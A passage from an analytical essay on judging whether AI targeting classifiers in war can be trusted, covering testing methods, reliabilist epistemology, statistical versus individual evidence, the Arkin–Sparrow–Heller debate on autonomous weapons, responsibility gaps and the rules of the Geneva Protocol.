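A silent run with one copy cannot show whether several copies would fail at the same time. Evaluators can run several copies in different places and look at the number of errors on each day as well as the average. They can also expose all the copies to a common problem, such as a wrong clock or jammed satellite navigation. In use, a military can limit the damage by installing updates on a few copies first and by stopping the whole fleet when one copy makes an unexplained error. Stopping the fleet works only if someone finds the error quickly.

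Using systems from different companies should help, but less than one might expect. According to Vals, many of the models it tested marked the school in Minab. If the companies trained their models on similar images, or if the same features mislead the models, a second model may repeat the first one's mistake.

### Human experience also transfers imperfectly

People can be badly prepared for new conditions too, as Patriot's crews were in 2003. According to an Army briefing from that year, quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft had weakened. The British inquiry found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had trained on generic threats rather than Iraqi ones, and had no training in recognising false alarms.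 The Defense Science Board also counted a third friendly-fire incident, in which an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery mistaken for an enemy missile system.

Rejecting a machine just because its accuracy falls in a new place would be unfair, since human analysts may do worse there too. If a move to the mountains reduced the machine's accuracy from 98 to 90 percent, it would still be more accurate than analysts who fell from 95 to 85 percent, but less accurate than analysts who fell only to 93 percent. The original scores do not show which will happen.

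People have some advantages in unfamiliar conditions. An officer can tell analysts in one sentence that friendly aircraft may have broken identification equipment tonight, and the analysts can take that into account immediately. Developers of an image classifier would usually have to change the software or retrain it, then test it again. Sparrow and colleagues note that militaries have relied on human training and common sense to prevent some kinds of failure, and that testers will have to check a machine for these failures explicitly. Hawley also expects people to handle ambiguous cases better than fixed algorithms, but only if they have the time and expertise, unlike the crew that shot down the Tornado, who had a minute to act and the wrong training.

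A military can repeat the silent run in each new theatre to measure the machine and the analysts again before it hands over the task there. If the gap between them were as large as in the vehicle test, about 500 independent cases would usually be enough to detect the machine's lead. The analysts would have to keep doing the work until the referees had established what those 500 vehicles were.

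## Whether a track record alone can justify trust

Suppose the machine again makes fewer errors than the analysts in the repeated silent run, with independent referees and enough cases. The commander still can't see why it classifies a particular truck as military. Whether good results alone justify acting on that classification is partly a philosophical question that more testing would not settle.

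### Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

Relying on something means acting on the expectation that it will work, as a climber relies on a rope. Trust in a fuller sense includes expectations about someone's intentions. A climber who trusts her partner expects him to care whether she falls. He would betray her if he let go out of boredom, but a rope cannot betray her because it has no intentions.

Pfaff also distinguishes trust, an attitude towards how an agent will treat one's goals or interests, from trustworthiness, which depends on the properties that lead to that attitude. The two do not always match. The West Point cadets were more willing to follow an adviser labelled as extensively tested, although it was no more likely to be right. A crew can also ignore a machine that deserves its trust.

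Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman studied how people use words connected with trust and found four groups of meanings: reliable, capable, sincere and ethical. Nathan Wood builds on their work in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*. The reliable and capable groups make up performance trust, and the sincere and ethical groups make up moral trust. A record of correct classifications supports only performance trust.

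A test can score an attack as correct even when soldiers would choose not to shoot. The former soldier Paul Scharre describes a little girl herding goats in Afghanistan who circled his sniper team and reported its position to the Taliban by radio. The team did not shoot her. Devitt (2020), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, notes that an autonomous weapon might have targeted her legally. A referee who scored only whether the weapon had recognised a combatant would then have marked it correct.

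Evaluators can include some moral conduct in the record. Wood argues that if an opaque system always refrained from attacking when targets were unclear or many civilians were likely to die, people could reasonably call it ethical, though the word fits a machine awkwardly. During a silent run, evaluators could log how often the system refrains and compare this with a legal adviser's decisions. The record could not show sincerity, since it is unclear how a machine could be sincere.

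So a track record cannot support every kind of trust. It is more likely to settle the narrower question of when someone is justified in believing what the machine reports.

### Reliabilism

Reliabilism, which the philosopher Alvin Goldman set out in the 1970s, is the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, meaning a process that tends to produce true beliefs. The person who holds the belief doesn't have to be able to give reasons for it, whereas one traditional view requires this.

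*Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (Smart, James and colleagues, 2020) uses an example from the philosopher Richard Feldman, in which a novice and an expert bird-watcher both correctly identify a pink-spotted flycatcher. The novice was guessing, so only the expert's belief is justified. Yet the expert could not describe the mental processes behind her answer, and might say only that she knows her birds. Image software trained on millions of bird pictures seems to be in the same position, and it might be right more often than she is.

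The best argument for accepting an opaque targeting system on its results is that people already trust things they can't explain. They read thermometers without knowing how they work and trust their own eyesight without understanding the brain. The analysts the system would replace are opaque too. An analyst can point to a gun barrel or a set of tracks, but probably can't say exactly how she recognised the vehicle. Rejecting the system because nobody can inspect its reasoning, while accepting hers, looks like a double standard.

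Under reliabilism, however, a belief is justified by its source's tendency to get things right, and a record is only evidence of that tendency. Goldman compares a reliable espresso machine with a bad one that happened to make one good cup. The first cups may taste the same, but only the reliable machine makes a good second cup more likely. Patriot reportedly succeeded in 41 of 42 engagements in 1991, but it was much less reliable than that. A belief that it had destroyed a particular warhead was therefore poorly justified, despite the reported record.

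### Computational reliabilism

A commander cannot check directly whether a process is reliable, so a theory for practical use has to include the evidence for reliability. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek 2018) develops such a theory, computational reliabilism, for computer simulations. It starts from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's idea of epistemic opacity. A process is opaque to someone who does not know all the steps that matter to its result. It is essentially opaque if no human could know them, for instance because a computer takes more steps than anyone could check in a lifetime.

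They argue that a person is justified in believing a result if a reliable computer process produced it, even if nobody can follow the steps. But they also hold that anyone who claims the process is reliable has to give reasons, which traditional reliabilism does not require.

Durán and Formanek name four sources of such reasons. The first is verification and validation, in which developers check that the program correctly carries out its design and then compare its results with the world. The second is robustness analysis, which tests whether differently built models agree. Two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one tracking individual people and the other whole populations, agreed well on when the epidemic would peak but differed by 5 to 10 percent on how many people it would infect. The third source is a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, and the fourth is expert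 knowledge, which they consider weak on its own.

The parallel test belongs mainly under validation. Durán and Formanek use "history of implementations" largely to mean the past results of the techniques used to build a system, such as a network design that has worked in earlier projects. A targeting system could do well in its own parallel test and still use a technique that has failed elsewhere, which would be a reason for doubt. They do not say how much each source should count.

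The sources have to be reliable as well. If a simulation needs random numbers and its generator produces a pattern, nobody should trust the results. In a parallel test, the machine's score depends on the referees, whose answers depend on photographs, witnesses and databases. Durán and Formanek admit they cannot say where this chain of dependence ends. Evaluators can stop when a further check is unlikely to change the answer, but they should first check whatever the machine and the referees have in common.

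Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning and groups the evidence into technical performance, scientific practice with computers, and the social processes by which people establish reliability. One of his examples should worry anyone who relies on an accuracy figure. In 2016, the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to sort people into criminals and non-criminals by their faces. Durán reports that it was right about 95 percent of the time. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 percent, about as good as guessing, so the original network had apparently found a real difference between the two sets of photographs.

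Under computational reliabilism, this classifier is still unreliable. Durán points out that high predictive accuracy does not establish scientific value, since Ptolemy's model of the planets predicted their positions well but was wrong about how they move. Developers can also raise accuracy by selecting the data and adjusting the settings.

The network's 95 percent accuracy measures how well it separated photographs of people who were wanted or had been convicted from other photographs. A strict follower of Goldman might call that process reliable by definition, but it doesn't follow that the network had learned to see criminality in a face, or that criminality is visible in faces at all. Vehicle classification is much safer in this respect, because a camera can record the differences between a tank and a tractor. Software that labels people as affiliated with an armed group is closer to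 the face classifier.

### Which cases does the figure describe?

A single identification belongs to many classes of cases at once, and each may have a different error rate. Philosophers call this the generality problem for reliabilism. Suppose the machine flags a bus in a dust cloud. In the invented test with 100 dusty cases, it identified 98 percent of all vehicles correctly but only 89 percent of those in dust. The narrowest class, buses in dust, fits this case best but has almost no data. If the test included three such buses and the machine got two right, its accuracy for that class was 67 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 21 to 94 percent.

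*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* argues that critics who say such weapons are too unreliable to use wrongly treat reliability as a simple measure that is straightforward to derive. Supporters who quote a single percentage make the same mistake.

The problem does not defeat reliabilism, because people already handle it with instruments. A thermometer has a stated range, and nobody tests it separately for each day of the week, since the day has no known effect on mercury. Evaluators can likewise divide the cases by features that might affect errors, such as dust, distance and vehicle type, and stop when further division no longer changes the error rate. If a class that matters has too few cases, they can test more of it or tell the commander that its error rate is unknown. But they cannot decide which features matter from the record alone, because that takes some understanding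 of how the machine works.

### Does reliability justify a moral decision?

Smart and colleagues accept that reliability can justify believing a machine's output, but deny that it can justify a decision that seriously affects someone's life. They argue that people must be able to contest such a decision and hold someone accountable for it. Their main example is COMPAS, an American tool that predicts reoffending. A prisoner who gets a high risk score cannot tell the software about circumstances that might lower it. They recommend surrounding the machine with a "moral wrapper" of human procedures that make challenges and accountability possible.

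A driver mistaken for a fighter can't contest the decision before the strike, whether a human analyst or a machine made the mistake. If the objection to machines rested on that, it would also rule out most bombing. But other people can contest the identification on his behalf. A second analyst can ask why a truck was parked at a clinic, and a lawyer can refuse approval. They can question a human analyst about her identification, but if an opaque machine made it, they can only look for other evidence.

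The argument therefore counts against using a track record in place of these checks, which the officers' account of Lavender suggests the army did. It does not rule out using a machine with a good record alongside them. With decision support, a military can carry out the checks before each strike, but with an autonomous weapon, people can question the targeting only before activation or after the attack.

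### Users and stakes

A machine's record may also fail to carry over from one user to another. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, argue that the reliable process has to include the person who forms the belief. Their example is a rescue robot whose display labels an object "door, 100%". A novice may conclude that the object is certainly a door, while someone who knows the software's limits will be more careful. The robot can also map radiation, but only from solid objects, so in a laboratory contaminated by something else the map would mislead a police officer who didn't know about this limit.

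Two officers in the district where 1 vehicle in 100 is military see the same flag from the machine. One knows that only a third of flags there are right and asks for another look. The other remembers the 98 percent from the test report and believes he is almost certainly looking at a military truck. The machine has the same error rate for both, but only the first officer formed his belief reliably. A defender of the track record can accept this and test trained users together with the machine after the silent run.

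Schmidt and Blatt also argue that higher stakes raise the standard for counting a process as reliable. They use a well-known example in which someone drives past a bank on Friday, sees a long queue and decides to come back on Saturday because he remembers it is open then. People tend to say he knows the bank will be open if little depends on it, but they are more inclined to say he should have checked if being wrong would be disastrous, even though his evidence is the same in both cases.

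They acknowledge that this view, known as pragmatic encroachment, is disputed. Its opponents say the stakes affect what a person should do, not what he knows. The dispute seems to matter little for a commander, because the rule for setting a threshold already requires a higher probability before a strike when a false positive is worse, however one defines knowledge.

Schmidt and Blatt add that higher stakes call for a fuller justification of the reliability claim. A commander who only raised the pass mark could still accept a high score from a very small test.

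Most users cannot judge such evidence themselves, so they depend on certifiers. Schmidt and Blatt say that certifiers need at least a "construction model", which lists the system's main parts and design choices, the problems its developers expect, and what they have done about them. Computational reliabilism therefore still requires some transparency. Schmidt and Blatt also think that trust in certifiers depends on public scrutiny that can expose misconduct. Much of a military's testing is secret, so soldiers and the public have less reason to trust its certifiers unless someone independent can see the classified results.

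### Pfaff's idea of fit

Pfaff accepts reliability as a standard for software that identifies enemy vehicles, because people can in principle check the answers and retrain the model. He rejects it for predictions of an enemy's intentions and for recommended plans. The best available plan can still fail, and a plan based on a coincidence in the data can succeed. He borrows the economists John Kay and Mervyn King's distinction between puzzles, which have a right answer, and mysteries, which have no objectively correct solution. More data can help solve a puzzle but will not remove the uncertainty in a mystery.

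For mysteries, Pfaff proposes judging the "cognitive fit" between the whole team of people and machines and its surroundings. After every round of decisions, staff would ask whether the team noticed the relevant facts, presented them clearly, and produced plausible explanations that suited the situation. They would also ask whether those explanations led to timely decisions and whether the team revised them when events went differently, and they would look for signs that the team's picture was drifting away from reality.

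This is a sensible way to run a headquarters, but the line between puzzles and mysteries is less clear than Pfaff's examples make it seem. Whether an enemy will attack tomorrow will be known by tomorrow night, so evaluators could take 100 occasions on which the software gave a 70 percent chance of attack and check whether about 70 attacks followed. But wars rarely provide 100 comparable occasions, and a warning can change what the enemy does. Repeated assessments of fit would also give the team a track record, though with vaguer scoring and no pass mark.

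Pfaff writes that predators need to catch only enough prey to survive. That standard suits a staff looking for a workable plan, but not one that uses guesses about intentions to select people for attack, because an army can survive many mistakes that kill civilians.

Some classifications also depend on a person's intentions. A man with a rifle may be a fighter or a farmer guarding sheep. *Targeting people* (2019), by Article 36, a group that campaigns on weapons, argues that detecting a firearm is not enough to make the person holding it a valid target, even when combined with data on clothing, gestures, height or location. Pfaff's concession about vehicles therefore does not apply to people without uniforms.

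### If 98 of 100 are fighters

Suppose reliable intelligence shows that 98 of the 100 men in a camp are fighters, but not which two are civilians. If a drone spots one of the men alone on a road, the chance that he is a fighter is 98 percent. Now suppose a targeting system flags a man in another group, where half the people are fighters. If the system wrongly flags 2 percent of civilians and misses 2 percent of fighters, the chance that this man is a fighter is also 98 percent. Many people would feel that the second case gives a better reason to attack, although the probabilities are equal.

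The table compares following each kind of evidence until the military has struck 100 people.

| | Strike everyone in the camp | Strike only people the machine flags |
|---|---|---|
| People considered | 100 | 200 |
| Fighters struck | 98 | 98 |
| Civilians struck | 2 | 2 |
| Civilians spared | 0 | 98 |

Two civilians die in each case, but the two rules treat civilians differently. In the camp, being a civilian gives a man no protection, while under the second rule it gives him a 98 percent chance of being spared. A count of deaths per strike does not show this difference.

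The philosopher Robert Nozick's account of knowledge explains why this might matter. As Devitt presents it, a soldier's belief has to track the facts to count as knowledge, so the soldier would believe something different if the facts were different. If the man from the camp were one of the two civilians, the statistic would be the same and so would the soldier's belief. But if the man flagged by the machine were a civilian, the machine would probably have cleared him.

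Smart and colleagues explain this in terms of causes. A tool may give the correct re-arrest rate for 10,000 prisoners, but that rate does not explain why a particular prisoner would be re-arrested. Similarly, the man on the road did nothing to make the 98 percent figure apply to him except be in the camp.

Courts have sometimes refused to decide a case on odds alone. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), a driver in Massachusetts said a bus had forced her into a parked car at night. Her main evidence that the bus belonged to Rapid Transit was that the company ran the only licensed bus line on that street. The state's highest court held that favourable odds were not enough. Courts do accept DNA matches, whose strength is also statistical, but a match depends on testing the accused person's own DNA, and an innocent person would probably not match.

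A sceptic can answer that courts also convict on eyewitness testimony, which is probably wrong more than 2 percent of the time. If accuracy is what matters, preferring a witness to a better statistic will lead to more wrongful convictions. This objection is serious when there is nothing else to go on, but in targeting, more evidence is often available. A commander who attacks on the group figure alone gives up useful information. If the machine examined the man from the camp and cleared him, the chance that he was a fighter would fall from 98 to 50 percent. If it flagged him, the chance would rise to 99.96 percent.

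However, evidence about a particular person isn't always stronger. In a place where only 1 person in 100 is a fighter, someone flagged by the same machine has a 33 percent chance of being one, far below the 98 percent for the camp. Most of the machine's identifications there would be wrong, so any one of them is a poor reason to attack.

A classifier may also seem to identify people individually while relying only on a group statistic. Suppose a test covers 1,000 people: 480 fighters, who are all men of military age; 20 civilian men of the same age; and 500 women, children and old people. Software that flagged every man of military age would be right about 980 people, an accuracy of 98 percent, but it would flag all 20 civilian men. Article 36 warns that the categories behind "signature strikes", attacks based on patterns of appearance or behaviour, have reduced the protection of civilian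 men of military age. Evaluators can check whether software relies on such categories by measuring the false positive rate among the civilians who most resemble the fighters, which is 100 percent in this example.

Geneva Academy's *Defending the Boundary* refers to "categorical" targeting that humanitarian law permits. For example, a soldier may generally fire at an enemy in uniform without knowing anything else about him. But a uniform marks someone as a combatant, which age or living in a certain district does not. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) quotes the basic rule that combatants must "not make civilians the object of attack". Someone who strikes all 100 men in the camp one by one knows that two of those attacks will be aimed at civilians.

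### Devitt's two standards

A track record counts every right answer as a success, including those that were right by accident. Devitt gives the example of a soldier in a tank who receives a warning from a usually reliable data feed that civilians are walking past her target. An enemy has taken over the feed and invented the warning, but by coincidence civilians are there. Her belief is true, and the feed's past reliability seems to justify it, yet few philosophers would say she knows it.

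Devitt deals with such cases using Ernest Sosa's virtue epistemology. Sosa calls a belief apt if it is true because of the believer's skill, as when an archer hits the target through good aim and not because a gust of wind corrected a bad shot. A classifier could be right by luck if most military trucks in the test stood in front of army buildings and it had learned to recognise the buildings. Evaluators can check for this by testing the classifier on photographs of the same trucks somewhere else.

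Sosa also distinguishes animal knowledge, which is skilled but unreflective, from reflective knowledge, which includes an understanding of where the belief came from. Devitt combines Sosa's view with Bayesian epistemology, in which degrees of belief range from 0 to 1 and change with the evidence.

She describes three imaginary systems. The first acts only when it has knowledge, so it is dependable within a small range of tasks. She compares it to the Phalanx, which checks whether an object is approaching, could manoeuvre to hit the ship and has a speed within set limits. The second is a supply vehicle that acts on probabilities and keeps driving when it is unsure. The third combines both standards. It can navigate and classify what it sees on a reasonable degree of belief, but it needs reflective knowledge and suitable human input before it uses lethal force.

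This division seems good because it requires less caution from a drone when turning left than when killing someone. Under it, a track record is evidence of skill but not of reflection. The weakness is that nobody has shown how to build the reflective part. Devitt suggests that layers of probabilistic models might achieve it one day, and leaves open what level of competence would justify releasing such a weapon. Her example of an existing system, the Tomahawk missile, corrects its course by comparing the ground with stored maps, which is much simpler than knowing whether the target building is still a barracks.

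### Do soldiers need explanations?

Many proposals for trustworthy AI call for explanations, produced by the system or by separate software that analyses it. An explanation might highlight the part of an image that most influenced the answer. Wood argues that trust does not require explanations, since people trust each other without seeing into each other's minds. Some explanations are as opaque as the system they describe, and a wrong one may damage trust more than having none. A plausible explanation could even mislead a soldier into ignoring a justified feeling that something is wrong.

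Wood thinks familiarity matters more. He compares the soldier with the handler of a military dog, who cannot explain the dog's mind but can often sense when it is about to misbehave. An autonomous system's handlers would join its training, see the data and the system's mistakes, and try to make it fail. They would also help repair it and be responsible for what it did. Wood recognises that the comparison has limits, because one software fault can spread through a whole network, and people shouldn't risk their lives to save a machine as they might for a dog.

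His proposal is appealing, but the handlers' intuition would need to be tested too. Patriot's crews knew their equipment and had learned to trust it too much. Evaluators could ask handlers to mark the cases where they distrust the machine before anyone knows the answers. Suppose they marked 50 of 1,000 cases, and the machine was wrong about 10 of those and 10 of the other 950. Its error rate would be 20 percent in the marked cases and about 1 percent in the rest, so the handlers' intuition would be very useful. Unlike a dog, though, the machine can be updated, and an update could make that intuition useless overnight.

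*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) argues that without explanations, operators may be unwilling to trust a system's recommendations and people have difficulty diagnosing its failures. Explanations can also help users avoid some accidents.

The two positions conflict less when one considers who needs the explanation. A soldier with 20 seconds to decide will seldom have time to judge whether a highlighted patch of pixels is a good reason for the classification, and may do better with a tested warning that conditions are unfamiliar to the system. Developers and testers have more time and need explanations more. The silent trial in Toronto showed that the kidney model had failed, but the team could fix it only after learning that the file format was the cause. Testers who discover that a classifier recognises trucks by their tyre tracks can expect trouble on paved roads,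 even if every truck in its three-year record was on sand.

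## Whether an imperfect system that beats humans should be used

Suppose testers look for such a fault and find none. The machine recognises trucks by their shape, and it will be as accurate wherever the military plans to use it as it was in testing. It still misclassifies 2 percent of vehicles, while the analysts misclassify 5 percent. Whether the military should use it is a moral and legal question, and people who accept these numbers can still disagree.

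### The argument from fewer mistakes

The simplest reason to use the machine is that fewer civilians would die. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, argues that machines could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers, and his reasons go beyond accuracy. A soldier who is unsure whether someone is armed may shoot first to stay alive. A robot has no life to protect, so a commander can have it wait or move closer, and accept its loss if the person opens fire. It also feels no anger or panic and need not be prone to "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress fit new information into a story they already believe. Arkin thinks this helps explain why the *Vincennes* shot down an airliner.

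A silent run would measure few of these advantages, because nobody is shooting at the machine and it cannot choose to move closer. If Arkin is right, a record of 98 percent accuracy could understate the benefit of handing targeting decisions to the machine.

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin suggests that robots that perform better than human soldiers could reduce civilian casualties "even if still imperfect". No weapon would meet a standard of perfection, and the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, calls the choice of human soldiers as the standard a crucial move in the debate. Arkin's claims are fairly modest. His laboratory had tested its prototype only in simulation, and he wanted militaries to use such robots in narrow, well-defined situations alongside soldiers. He also supported a moratorium until the technology met international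 standards.

In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, the law professor Kevin Jon Heller argues that critics unknowingly hold machines to the wrong standard, that of an idealised soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and keeps fear under control. On this view, someone who objects that a machine cannot tell a real surrender from a fake one has to show that soldiers can. Fighters have feigned protected status for centuries, and Heller infers that they would have stopped if it did not fool people.

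His evidence about machines has the opposite weakness. He cites software that sorted photographs of consumer goods into a thousand categories with 94.78 percent accuracy to show that machines recognise objects as well as people do. But consumer goods are not disguised to avoid an air strike, as military targets may be. In *War and Technology*, the military ethicist Shannon French similarly objects that Arkin's claim is hard to test while he compares real soldiers with robots that do not exist yet. A parallel test would answer that objection by scoring soldiers and machines on the same cases. If the machine wins, critics can no longer base their case on an idealised soldier.

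### Who bears the risk

Sparrow objects that Arkin's standard depends on a controversial moral theory that judges actions by their consequences. Many people reject that theory because it seems to allow harming a few to help many. The philosophers Simpson and Müller also reject it in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2015), but they still defend using such weapons. They ask whether each person at risk could reasonably accept their use.

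They imagine 20 million people who each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, and compare ways of reducing that risk.

| Policy | Risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Halve everyone's risk | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| Protect most, endanger some | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for 1 million | 11 |
| Protect everyone, but unequally | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for 10 million | 10 |
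| Protect everyone equally | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Protecting most people while endangering some saves more lives than halving everyone's risk, but it protects the others by making a million people five times as likely to die. Protecting everyone, but some more than others, seems acceptable because nobody is worse off than before. Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons could protect people in this way. The attacker's soldiers would avoid the risk of combat altogether, and civilians on the other side would face less risk than from a human army. Protecting everyone equally would be fairer still, but the technology does not make that possible.

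They therefore set two conditions: the weapons must put civilians at less risk than an all-human army would, and that risk must be as low as technologically feasible. A weapon that saved a thousand of the attacker's soldiers but made enemy civilians slightly less safe would fail the first condition.

The test concerns each civilian's risk, which can rise even as the error rate falls. In the invented district, if analysts had time to examine only 500 of the 10,000 vehicles, replacing them with a machine that examined every vehicle would raise a civilian driver's risk from about 0.25 percent to 2 percent, so this use of the machine would fail the test.

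Using the machine can also shift risk from one group of civilians to another. Suppose the district's civilian vehicles are 9,000 cars and 900 pick-up trucks, and the analysts have time to examine them all. They misidentify 5 percent of each. The machine misidentifies 1 percent of the cars and 12 percent of the pick-ups, which makes 198 errors instead of 495. The average driver is much safer, but people in pick-ups are more than twice as likely to die as before. Simpson and Müller's reasoning seems to rule this out, since a pick-up driver has no reason to accept it. The military could instead use the machine for cars and keep the analysts for pick-ups, which would produce 135 errors and leave neither group worse off.

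### Responsibility for the remaining errors

In 2007 Sparrow posed a problem that Simpson and Müller treat as the most important argument against autonomous weapons. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly shown they want to surrender. Its designers built it to learn, so they could not predict what it would do. The commander who launched it did not order the attack, and nobody can meaningfully punish the machine. Sparrow concluded that if nobody can be held responsible for such killings, using the weapon is wrong.

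Simpson and Müller compare autonomous weapons to child soldiers. A child may partly understand what he is doing, but the adults who armed him and led him into battle are responsible for the people he kills. Likewise, people who deploy a machine that is unfit for the task cannot escape responsibility by pointing to its autonomy.

They do accept that a machine may sometimes kill a civilian without anyone being to blame. Engineers design a bridge to a "tolerance level", the reliability it ought to have. If a once-in-300-years flood destroys a properly built bridge, the deaths may be nobody's fault. For a weapon, public authorities would have to set the tolerance level, engineers would have to meet it, and commanders would have to stay within the conditions it covers. Anyone who failed to do their part would be to blame, but if they all did it, a rare mistaken killing would be a tragedy that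 was nobody's fault. Someone might still owe compensation, as a drug company might for a known side effect of a worthwhile drug.

Heller adds that such gaps already exist with human soldiers. A soldier who honestly mistakes an ambulance for a tank has not committed a war crime, even if he was grossly careless. The gap therefore counts against machines only if it is larger for them. Heller admits that a culprit may be hard to find because so many people help to design and operate an autonomous weapon, but he expects computer logs to help. He also points out that one guilty person is enough to close the gap. If a weapon kills police officers because it mistakes their uniforms for military ones, a programmer who tested it may have known about the fault even if the military officer who activated it did not.

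These replies seem to refute the claim that nobody could ever be responsible. They are less comforting to victims, because they show only that using machines may be no worse than an arrangement in which careless killings often go unpunished.

A track record also changes who can be blamed. Nobody may know that the machine confuses ambulances with troop carriers until it is tested. Once evaluators report the fault, a commander who sends the machine to a road used by ambulances cannot call an attack on one unforeseeable. This gives the military an incentive not to look for such faults, which is another reason to have independent evaluators.

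### Respect for the people under attack

Some critics would object even to a machine that never made a mistake. Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, argued that a machine cannot do justice to the gravity of a decision to use force, even if it is more accurate than a person. Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer wrote in 2019 that an autonomous weapon reduces its victim to a data point.

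Sparrow develops this idea from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. He argues that the duty to distinguish fighters from civilians rests partly on respect for people, including enemies, and that killing people by robot fails to show that respect. He acknowledges that the strongest form of the argument works only if the robot itself does the killing. If the robot is a tool with which an officer kills, whether its use is disrespectful depends on convention, meaning what people take such a killing to express. Sparrow thinks this is still enough to justify a ban, because conventions can matter a great deal. Burial customs differ between countries, for example, but throwing enemy bodies on a rubbish heap would express contempt almost anywhere.

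Heller treats the weapon as a tool and argues that if the objection were right, much of modern war would be wrong too. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the 1960s, seeks out any submarine within range, not one selected by the crew that fired it. Bomber crews at 25,000 feet do not see the faces of the people they kill. A critic could reply that some of these attacks are disrespectful too, and that militaries should not add to them. Heller concedes that nobody can disprove the belief that killing by machine is wrong in itself.

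Anyone who holds that belief has to accept that, at the error rates from the vehicle test, civilians would face two and a half times the risk of a mistaken attack so that a person rather than a machine made the mistake. Sparrow himself grants that fewer civilian deaths would be a strong reason to use the weapons. Heller also quotes three philosophers who have moral doubts about autonomous weapons but accept that a cut in civilian deaths from 10,000 to 1,000 might outweigh those doubts. The objection is more persuasive when the machine's advantage is small or uncertain.

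### Mistakes that no competent soldier would make

French argues that the kind of error matters as well as the number. Her child's summer camp used facial recognition to find photographs of each camper for the parents. The software flagged six photographs as showing her child, while French found 61 herself. Four of the six were correct. Of the other two, one showed a child who looked nothing like hers, and one showed only trees and other objects. She calls the comparison unscientific, but no reasonable person would have made either mistake.

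A targeting system's error is not worse just because it is strange. A person killed because software mistook a tripod for a rifle is no worse off than one killed because a frightened soldier made the same mistake. People also make mistakes out of exhaustion or revenge that machines would not.

But strange errors can be harder for civilians to avoid. Civilians learn what alarms soldiers, so they slow down at checkpoints and keep their hands visible. They can't protect themselves if nobody knows that the machine misclassifies a certain roof rack as a rocket launcher. A human reviewer can easily catch some of these errors, though. Anyone who glanced at the photograph of the trees would have noticed the mistake, so French's example is a better argument for keeping a reviewer than for rejecting the machine.

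In her other example, a person avoided a mistake. In Somalia in 1992, an American colonel, Michael Campbell, had orders to destroy three tanks outside a poor civilian community. Their turrets turned towards his troops, and his subordinates urgently asked to fire. Something made him hesitate. Then the hatches opened and children climbed out. The fighters had abandoned the tanks, and the children had been playing in them.

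A classifier would have been right to label these objects as tanks, and the attack would still have killed the children. The story does not show how often soldiers hesitate at the right moment, since nobody counts the occasions when they fire. Arkin might answer that a robot could have waited because it had no life to lose. But infantry were standing around the colonel's tanks, so waiting put people at risk whether a soldier or a robot made the decision.

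### More wars and more strikes

The objection Heller finds most persuasive is that these weapons could make wars easier to start. Democracies are reluctant to lose their own soldiers. Experiments by Robert Johns and Graeme Davies in two Western countries found that people also support military action less when it kills more foreign civilians. A weapon that spared both groups would weaken two restraints on going to war.

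Suppose a war fought by people would kill 1,000 civilians through mistaken identity, and machines would reduce this to 400. If the government then fought three such wars instead of one, 1,200 civilians would die this way.

Heller replies that the same objection applies to drones, high-altitude bombing and even sniper rifles, and that a ban would expose the soldiers of a country defending itself, such as Ukraine. These are good arguments against banning one type of weapon, but they do not show that the effect is small. Nobody knows its size, and a parallel test cannot measure it because the test, like Simpson and Müller's comparison, takes the war as given.

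An increase in strikes within one war is easier to control, because a commander can limit how many vehicles the machine examines or how many attacks are based on its output.

### What the law requires in each attack

The main rules are in the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law. The table lists the most relevant rules alongside what the invented vehicle test measures.

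| Rule | What an attacker must do | What the vehicle test measures |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Direct attacks only at fighters and military objects, including civilians only while they take a direct part in the fighting | How often the machine classifies a vehicle correctly |
| Proportionality | Refrain if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage | Nothing, because evaluators did not count bystanders or judge the value of a target |
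| Precautions | Do everything feasible to verify the target and minimise civilian harm, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be protected | The quality of one check, made once |
| Doubt | Treat a person whose status is in doubt as a civilian | How much doubt remains, if the machine's stated confidence is reliable |

A correct classification can still lead to an unlawful attack. If the machine identifies a military truck beside a crowded market, someone has to decide whether destroying it is worth the expected civilian deaths. That depends on what the truck is carrying, whether the military could attack it later on an empty road, and how much its loss would help the wider operation. Heller, who is generally optimistic about these weapons, agrees that machines will struggle with such judgements in some environments.

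A person who surrenders is also protected, even in uniform. Heller thinks machines could recognize many surrenders, because surrender depends on visible signs such as raised hands or a white flag. A test on vehicles provides no evidence about whether a system can recognize those signs.

None of these rules sets a permitted error rate. An attacker who makes an honest mistake after careful checks has not necessarily broken the law, so a 2 percent error rate does not make the machine unlawful. But an attacker owes these duties in every attack, so the machine's overall accuracy is not enough to make each one lawful.

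A high average accuracy can hide attacks that should not happen. Suppose 98 of every 100 vehicles the machine flags are military. The machine might assign a 99.9 percent probability of being military to 90 of them and 81 percent to the other ten. Striking all 100 would mean attacking ten vehicles that each had almost a one in five chance of being civilian. The commander has to weigh the doubt about each vehicle, and cannot justify striking those ten by citing the reliability of the other 90 identifications.

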